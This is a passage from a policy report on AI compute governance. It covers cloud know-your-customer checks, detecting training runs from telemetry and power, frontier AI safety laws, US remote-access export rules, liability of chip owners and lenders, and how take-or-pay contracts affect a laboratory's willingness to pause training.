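Some policy researchers want to use what operators can see. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American cloud companies check their largest AI customers much as banks check account holders. They were concerned partly about a gap in US export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips over the internet when they could not buy them. Renting also gives a government finer control than selling, because a cloud company can end a customer's access, while an exported chip is hard to get back.

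Under their scheme, the checks would begin when a customer approached a set amount of computing. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, both among the leading models at the time. The cloud company would verify the identities of the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners (people who control the customer or hold at least 25% of it). It would ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would also watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

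Heim and colleagues expanded this into four roles:

| Role | What the cloud company would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good against opportunistic thieves, poor against well-funded expert attackers |
| Record keeper | Keep data on customers and the computing they use | High, since companies already collect most of it |
| Verifier | Check customers' identity, the amount of computing and the type of work | Likely for large workloads, but not for claims about code or data |
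| Enforcer | Restrict customers that break the rules | High for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The idea is appealing because there are few large cloud companies and each serves several AI developers. Governments already use private companies this way. Airlines, for example, have to verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Cloud companies could keep most of their records to themselves and report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

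Confidential computing, which stops an operator from reading a laboratory's data, may eventually also help regulators verify narrow claims about code and data. A chip could sign a statement that a laboratory had run a certain safety test, or had not trained on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach, along with meters on the chip that would count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. In 2024 nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

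### How long 10²⁶ operations take

A widely discussed threshold is 10²⁶ operations for one training run. A US executive order required developers to report runs above that size from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025. An operator can estimate whether a customer could have reached the threshold:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a laboratory uses 100,000 Blackwell-class chips at 40% utilisation, meaning that the work achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed. Assume each chip has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about what Nvidia states for its B200.

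100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days

Blackwell chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the same run could take less than a week. An operator that knows only the chip-hours cannot tell which number format the customer used, so its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

Now suppose the laboratory gets its 100,000 chips from four suppliers.

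| Operator | Chips | Operations in 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | 40,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Cloud company B | 30,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Contractor running leased chips | 20,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Competitor with spare capacity | 10,000 | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 100,000 | 10²⁶ |

No operator sees even half of the threshold. The investment vehicle that owns the 20,000 leased chips sees only its rent.

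Spreading a single training run across four companies' sites would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data very quickly. A laboratory could more easily train in stages, moving the partly trained model from one supplier to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total amount. An operator that supplied all 100,000 chips for only four days would still see that its customer was computing fast enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in two weeks.

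They also argue that splitting a run among suppliers would usually be impractical. Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the largest existing run, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten suppliers to stay below it at each one.

That argument is weaker for a threshold of 10²⁶, because the laboratories now have many more chips. If Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 correctly, its whole fleet could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days at 40% utilisation. Colossus 1 alone could do it in about two weeks, even if none of its 220,000 GPUs were faster than an H100. Anthropic took over that site mainly to serve Claude's users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.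 A rule that relied only on chip-hours could therefore flag the site twice a month even if nobody had trained a model there.

### Recognising a training run

Operators need a way to tell training from other work. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they are doing, that software compare the declaration with the operator's measurements, and that staff investigate any mismatch. Earlier research produced software that recognised types of AI work with about 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

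Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got better results than earlier studies in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Accuracy was lower for some of the work they had deliberately disguised. The tests also used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses for training.

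Software under the operator's control reads these measurements, so the operator could falsify them. This matters little when a cloud company is checking its customer, but a regulator that suspects the operator needs its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They could still detect most of the training they tried to disguise, and the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. But a regulator using this method would need physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site.

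A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the pattern even when its speed changes. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A site that tested every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day, so a regulator would have to combine many readings before acting. Over a full day, the software caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise in the paper, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise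 took roughly two to four times as much computing.

These results are promising, but they come from simulated data centres. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm. A landlord would need a better meter too, because the method requires at least two readings a second and a billing meter may record only one every 15 minutes.

Knowing that someone is training a model does not reveal how large the run is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this separate problem by deriving an upper limit on the computing that a given power record could conceal. It describes the tightness of such limits as an open question.

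The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Models can also become more capable by using more compute to answer a question, which a rule about training would not cover.

### When the owner does not run the chips

Heim and colleagues focus on companies that both own and operate data centres. AI XPV could do very little of what they propose. It could easily verify its one tenant's identity, but it has no records of chip-hours.

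Egan and Heim define a compute provider more broadly, in a way that could include companies supplying only hardware. Applying their definition to AI XPV would be useful only if the vehicle could get information from someone else. For example, its lease could require Anthropic or Fluidstack to send it monthly chip-hours. AI XPV would then pass on figures it could not check, and a regulator might as well ask Fluidstack directly.

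Customer checks can also identify a company other than the one using the chips. At the Texas campus described earlier, Hut 8's tenant is Nvidia, Lambda is to run the cloud service and Anthropic is to use it. If Hut 8 checked only its own customer, it would identify Nvidia and not Anthropic. A neocloud that rents chips to Microsoft would identify Microsoft, even if the chips ran OpenAI's models. Looking up beneficial owners would not solve this, because it reveals a company's shareholders and not the users of its computers. Egan and Heim's question about subletting is more useful, but it works only if every company in the chain answers it.

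Split ownership also has an advantage for regulators. When a laboratory and its operator belong to the same company, both benefit from hiding a violation. Heim and colleagues worry about the same thing with close financial partners, such as Anthropic and Amazon, and suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. TeraWulf develops no leading AI models and earns the same rent whatever the chips compute. A meter in its building would be a more independent check than a report from Amazon or Google, although TeraWulf would not want to upset the laboratory that fills its site. SpaceX has less reason than an investor to cover up for Anthropic, but it is the supplier Anthropic would least want examining its work, because the two compete.

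### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Critics of these schemes worry that governments would use cloud companies for surveillance. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk and note that in 2022 a US surveillance law gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Foreign customers might also move to countries with weaker rules. But the checks would cover only a few very large AI developers, and a count of their chip-hours contains no users' conversations. Confidential computing would add protection, because operators cannot hand over data they cannot read. The privacy objection is much stronger against a broad rule such as the US government's 2024 proposal to verify the identity of all foreign cloud customers.

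Trade secrets are harder to protect, because catching a laboratory that splits its work among suppliers requires someone to add up its computing across them. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information, but they note that competition law may restrict this. If Google and Amazon compared records, Google would also learn how much computing its competitor Anthropic was buying from Amazon.

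A central register of chip use would avoid that exchange. Each operator would report its customers' chip-hours to a public authority, and only the authority would see the totals. This would cover more than a register of chips, which records who buys them and where they go. As Rahman and Tajdari argue, registering chips is not enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are used for.

The register would be valuable to spies and competitors. Reporting only every three months would make a leak less damaging, but a 13-day training run could end long before the authority heard about it. To intervene during a run, the authority would need much more frequent reports, which would give laboratories more reason to fear a leak.

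Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. They expect a scheme for AI to cost far less, because it would cover few customers and use data that cloud companies already collect. This seems right for the hyperscalers, but the cost would be a greater burden for a small neocloud, and the rules could strengthen its largest competitors.

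Banking also shows that a duty to report achieves little without penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports increased sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid them, including splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

### Who should have to report

The laboratory is the best source for the total amount of computation, because it knows how many operations each training run used and what the run was for, whichever companies supplied the chips. But a laboratory that wanted to break the rules could also lie about its runs. Each operator sees only part of the total, but its billing records are hard for a customer to falsify. The laboratory should therefore have the main duty to report, and operators should report enough to let an authority check the laboratory's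 claims.

In the example above, the laboratory would report its training runs and list its four suppliers, and each operator would separately report the laboratory's chip-hours. If the laboratory reported 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training but the chip-hours were enough for 10²⁶, the authority could ask how the laboratory had used the remaining chip-hours. The use might be ordinary, such as serving customers, and the methods for recognising training could help to confirm it.

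A financial owner should have a much smaller duty. It could register its chips, name the operator and the tenant, and update the entry when either changed. AI XPV would file a short form listing its five sites, with Fluidstack as operator and Anthropic as tenant. The authority would then know which operator should report chip-hours to it, and investors would not be expected to judge a training run.

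This arrangement works least well for Google, which owns the chips, runs them and develops the models. All three reports would come from the same company, so an independent power meter or an outside inspector would be most useful in its case.

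## Which party the law holds responsible

Laws on advanced AI in the United States and Europe place nearly all their duties on the company that trains a model, and few on the companies that own or run the chips. The main exception is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It can apply to the owner or operator of a data centre abroad that provides computing power to companies based in China.

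Suppose an investment vehicle owns 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a neocloud runs them, and a laboratory with yearly revenue above $500 million uses them to train a model. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier training example, the laboratory would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 52 days.

### Safety laws that bind the developer

California's SB 53 was the first US law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU AI Act sets comparable duties for "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks.

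| Law | Who has to comply | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A person who "has trained" a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Anyone who trains a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
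| EU AI Act | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

All four laws would bind the laboratory if it offered its model in these places. The California wording, taken from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, would apply as soon as the laboratory started the run. The neocloud's staff keep the machines working but don't choose the data or decide to train the model, so on an ordinary reading they have not "trained" anything. Nor has the investment vehicle, which does even less. Similarly, SpaceX has duties for its own Grok models but not for a Claude model that Anthropic trains at Colossus.

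California's SB 53 places four main duties on developers, according to Mayer Brown (2025): publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to a state office, and report serious safety incidents to the same office. Some of these duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). A small laboratory owned by a large chip owner would therefore count as large, but if an independent investment vehicle owned the chips, its revenue would not be added to that of the laboratory renting them.

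New York originally defined large developers by what they spent on compute. In March 2026, lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

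The location of rented chips can affect whether New York's act applies. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. If Anthropic trained a model on its leased TPUs at Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, the act would cover the model even if nobody in New York could use it. In practice, the chips' location makes little difference because Anthropic already has customers in New York.

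Illinois goes further than New York and California by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Illinois and New York require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's definition of a provider also covers a company that pays a contractor to build a model and then sells it under its own name. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the laboratory in the test case would pass in less than three days. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

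All four laws count rented and owned compute alike, because their thresholds measure the operations used in training. In New York, for example, the total also includes later fine-tuning. A laboratory could not avoid the thresholds by leasing its chips or by splitting the run among several suppliers. This is an advantage over checks by operators, because each operator sees only its own part of the work.

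The state laws affect operators indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models. If those weights are on a neocloud's machines, the laboratory depends partly on the neocloud's security. The laboratory must also report a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, but it may not know about the theft unless the neocloud tells it. A careful laboratory would therefore write security and reporting duties into its contract with the neocloud, which would owe those duties to the laboratory and not to the state.

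A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now proposes to allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and her changes would not make chip owners responsible.

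### US attempts to bind owners and operators

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closest to covering all three companies in the test case. It told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Developers would report separately on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

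The order set an initial cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at theoretical peak speed, for machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. The 50,000 chips would just exceed it:

50,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second

The investment vehicle would have had to report the cluster because it acquired the chips, and the neocloud because it possessed them. The laboratory would have reported the training run. Officials could then have checked whether the run was plausible for a cluster of that size. But they would have needed to avoid counting the same chips twice, and the cluster reports did not have to name the user.

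In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. No federal duty to report large clusters has replaced it.

A second proposal, from January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal applied to companies offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers can run their own software. This definition covers the neocloud but probably not the investment vehicle, which leases out hardware. The checks would not have applied to an American laboratory.

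The identity checks rested partly on a separate order from 2021, so revoking Biden's AI order removed only part of their legal basis. There is still no public sign of a final rule.

California's SB 1047 would have put duties on whoever operated a large computing cluster. Before letting a customer use enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. In the test case, the bill would have made the neocloud responsible for stopping a training run but placed no duties on the investment vehicle.

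The bill's cost test also treated rented and owned chips alike. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version in which training met the test only if it cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. A laboratory with its own chips would have calculated its costs at that same price, even if it actually spent less.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. SB 53, which followed a year later, left out the duties for cluster operators. A legislative analysis for the California Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

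A House bill, H.R. 9183, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to file annual environmental reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). These reports could help show where large clusters are, but not who trains models on them. For now, a neocloud in Texas has no duty under the three state safety laws to report an American laboratory's training run, and nothing has replaced the federal proposals.

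### Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to companies based in China that receive chips in other countries. But the Commerce Department had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. A Malaysian company could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and keep them in Malaysia. On the usual reading of the rules, it could also lawfully rent them to a Chinese laboratory over the internet.

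In one case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the deal covered 32 GB200 systems and was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator formally owned the chips, but it bought them to meet demand from a Chinese customer it had already found.

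Larger Chinese companies have reportedly done the same. Telepolis reports claims that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in South-East Asia. ServerNews reports that ByteDance had also rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United States, which restricted their export, so the chips did not need to leave the country.

The Trump administration has alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Less detail is public about this allegation than about the Indonesian case.

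The Singapore-based company Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, but investigators also suspect it of a more serious offence, diverting the chips themselves to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). On 23 November 2026, the US government added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

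An inspector can check for diversion by looking for the chip in the building where it is supposed to be. A chip that a Chinese company rents remotely will still be there, so the inspector needs the operator's customer records to check for remote access.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published its new rule on 19 November. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

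The rule measures this amount in total processing performance, or TPP. For an H100, the rating is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The limit is 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it, as would five racks of GB200s. INF Tech's 32 systems would have totalled about seven times the limit. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers many customers that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. They could still run existing models or train smaller ones.

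The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese and other restricted customers receive, not to the size of the data centre. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Access through intermediaries also counts. The main exemption is for systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks.

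A change of customer can require a licence even if the chips don't move. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places the duty in that case on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". This wording is hard to apply to the test case, because the investment vehicle owns the chips but not the data centre. The vehicle could argue that the neocloud made the transfer by accepting the new customer.

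That argument might fail. Under the interpretation in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. As a precaution, a vehicle could use its lease to bar the neocloud from serving restricted customers and require it to share the results of customer checks.

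The result depends on where the chips are and who ultimately uses them:

| Location of the 50,000 chips | User | Effect of the remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Chinese laboratory | None, because the rule covers only data centres abroad |
| Malaysia | Chinese laboratory | The neocloud needs a licence; the chip supplier or the vehicle may need one too |
| Malaysia | Singapore reseller that serves a Chinese laboratory | The same, because indirect access counts |
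| Malaysia | American laboratory | None, though shipping the chips to Malaysia may need a separate licence |

The Texas row shows a large gap in the new rule, which covers a foreign customer renting chips abroad but not one renting them inside the United States, as ByteDance did from Oracle. The 2024 proposal for identity checks would have covered such a customer.

Another part of the rule requires the licence for shipping to Malaysia. It covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

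Chip suppliers must now collect evidence of a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot provide this evidence, BIS will presume that the supplier knows about a violation unless the supplier resolves the problem first. This gives suppliers a reason to look beyond their direct customers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its chips. Tracking would help detect diversion but would not identify the person using a chip remotely.

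Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were illegal, because it now reads its 2023 rule as requiring a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims "significant but contestable". Nvidia has told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

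WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because the bureau had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control remote access in the same way as exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and it will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

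Congress may act through a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts remote access. Eastland reported in early December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Lau and colleagues describe its ban on selling the most advanced chips to China as permanent, while Eastland describes it as lasting at least 18 months, so its length will depend on the final wording. A clear law on remote access would make the November rule harder to challenge in court.

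### Could an owner or lender be liable for harm?

Liability for breaking a safety law is separate from liability to people a model has harmed. Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois' SB 315, for example, and the act gives victims no new right to sue, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. A victim would have to rely mainly on general law, under which the laboratory is the natural defendant because it trained the model and decided how to test and release it.

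A claim against the investment vehicle would be much harder. Its chips worked, so a claim over defective hardware would fail. A court could find the investment vehicle negligent if it had supplied the chips to someone it knew, or had reason to know, was likely to use them dangerously. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment, and the usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. A passive owner that knows only whether the rent has been paid would rarely know that its customer was likely to misuse the chips.

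Car law also shows that legislators can change who is liable. Some states once held car owners liable for accidents caused by other people driving their cars, even if the owners had done nothing wrong. In 2005 Congress ended this liability for rental and leasing companies unless they were negligent or had committed a crime. Neither rule has ever covered AI chips, so ordinary negligence law applies.

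The neocloud is more exposed to liability because it can see more and can act. If another company tells it that a model on its machines is breaking into hospital computers, and it does nothing for a week, a victim could argue that it should have cut off the model. But supplying a general service to someone who does harm is not usually enough to make the supplier liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

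A case about the chatbot company Character Technologies came closer to holding a supplier responsible. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against Google to continue, including claims that it had supplied part of the product and had aided Character Technologies. Still, the case offers little support for suing a company that only owns the chips. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Google's alleged role also went well beyond renting out chips, since the chatbot's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there.

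A revised EU directive may make it easier for European victims to sue an AI laboratory, because it treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Makers of defective components can also be liable, which could in principle include a cloud company whose faulty service made a product unsafe. An investment vehicle that leased out chips without defects would have made neither the model nor a defective component.

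Lenders are even further removed from how the chips are used. They could face more liability if, after a default, they took control of the chips and ran a dangerous model themselves. If Broadcom took over Anthropic's lease and found another user, that user would normally be responsible for its own models. Broadcom might bear some responsibility if it ignored an obvious danger when choosing the user.

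### Should the law extend liability to owners and lenders?

One argument for extending liability to owners and lenders is that lenders have influence they don't currently use for safety. They could refuse to finance a laboratory that lacks adequate testing, or make outside audits a condition of the loan. Owners and lenders also profit from a laboratory's growth without paying for harm to outsiders, and after a disaster the laboratory might not have enough money to compensate everyone.

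US law on toxic waste has tested a version of this idea. The 1980 Superfund law can make the current owner of a polluted site pay to clean it up, even if someone else caused the pollution. The law protects lenders that hold property only as security and don't take part in managing it. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could lose this protection by having enough influence over how a borrower handled waste. Lenders objected, and in 1996 Congress made clear that a lender had to actually take part in management to lose the protection.

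The influence test would discourage chip owners from asking about safety. An investment vehicle that asked for safety reports would learn more and might gain influence, which would increase its risk of having to pay. An operator that monitored its machines for dangerous activity would face the same problem. A law that extended liability would need to protect companies that look for problems and report them.

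Holding the investment vehicle liable would also do little for victims. AI XPV has about $0.8 billion of equity against $34.5 billion of debt, and its main assets are the chips and the lease. If the chips are security for that debt, as is usual, the money from selling them would go to the lenders before victims. To provide much more money for victims, the law would have to make the lenders liable or require the vehicle to buy insurance. Either would raise the cost of the loans, and the laboratory would probably pay the increase through higher rent.

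It would also be hard to decide which owner was responsible. A laboratory might train a model on one company's chips, improve it on a second company's and run it for customers on a third's. The model could cause harm a year after the training lease ended. Making all three owners liable would give each a reason to check the laboratory, but none could have prevented the harm alone.

The case for extending liability is strongest for operators that know about a specific danger and can stop it. SB 1047 would at least have ensured that operators could shut down a customer's work. The case for extending liability to passive owners and lenders is weak because they lack the information and technical skill to judge a model.

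Nuclear law offers another way to make sure victims receive compensation. International treaties make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident and require it to carry insurance or other financial security, so suppliers and lenders do not have to judge the plant's safety. The equivalent for AI would be to make the laboratory liable and require it to carry insurance. The insurer would then have a reason to examine the laboratory's testing before agreeing to a policy. But insurers might be unwilling to cover the worst disasters, and nuclear treaties usually allow a cap on what the operator pays. Governments would have to decide who pays for harm above that limit.

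## How fixed payments and supplier stakes bear on a lab's decisions

Chip owners and lenders have few legal duties regarding what a model does, but their contracts can influence the laboratory that trains it. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the capacity even if it leaves the chips idle. A laboratory that owes billions of dollars a month may be reluctant to stop a training run over a safety concern. Some suppliers also own shares in the laboratory or lend it money, which gives them a financial interest in its growth.

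### What Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the chips

In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Later filings give larger totals, but the 80% figure comes from the amounts in the draft.

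| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No; it must make up any shortfall in its spending |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No; similar terms apply |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
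| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The first four amounts add up to $413.7 billion, which is 80% of the total.

A short pause may cost Anthropic less under the cloud contracts than under the leases. Its commitment to Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033. If Google measures any shortfall in spending only at the end, Anthropic could use fewer chips for a month and make up the spending later. Public accounts do not specify how often Google measures it. Under the Broadcom leases, Anthropic owes fees every quarter and cannot make up for an idle month later.

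Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than 3% of what it owed the four suppliers. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, although it expects its growth rate to fall over time.

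Fixed payments put pressure on Anthropic even when all its chips are busy. To pay its suppliers in 2028, it needs far more revenue than it has now, and it gets new revenue largely by releasing better models.

### What an idle month costs

Anthropic's commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years comes to $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year. That figure excludes interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Once all the chips have arrived, leaving them idle for a month would waste about $2.1 billion of rent:

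$125.2 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $2.1 billion a month

Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. The rent estimated earlier for AI XPV's racks alone is about $0.7 billion a month. Turning the chips off would save little by comparison. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of equipment uses about $36 million of electricity in 30 days, or roughly 5% of that rent.

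Anthropic would owe the $2.1 billion in rent with or without a pause, so the extra cost of pausing comes mainly from releasing the next model late. A take-or-pay contract makes a pause more costly because the lab can't save money by using fewer chips.

Suppose a lab pauses a training run for a month. The chips cost $1 billion a month, and the delay costs the lab $3 billion in sales.

| Arrangement | Saved or earned during the pause | Net cost of the pause |
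|---|---|---|
| The laboratory pays by the hour and gives up the chips | $1 billion saved | $2 billion |
| The laboratory has a take-or-pay contract and leaves the chips idle | Nothing | $3 billion |
| The laboratory has a take-or-pay contract and uses half the chips to serve more customers | $1 billion earned | $2 billion |

The last row assumes that each dollar spent on computing brings in $2 of sales, slightly less than Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. In this example, the take-or-pay contract adds $1 billion to the cost of pausing, unless the lab finds another use for the chips.

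A lab that had bought its chips outright would also lose a month of their useful life, but it would not have to pay rent. Fixed payments are therefore most dangerous for a lab that is short of money. Anthropic is not short of money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That would cover the $2.1 billion monthly rent for more than five years, although the company has many other bills.

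### Moving chips from training to customers

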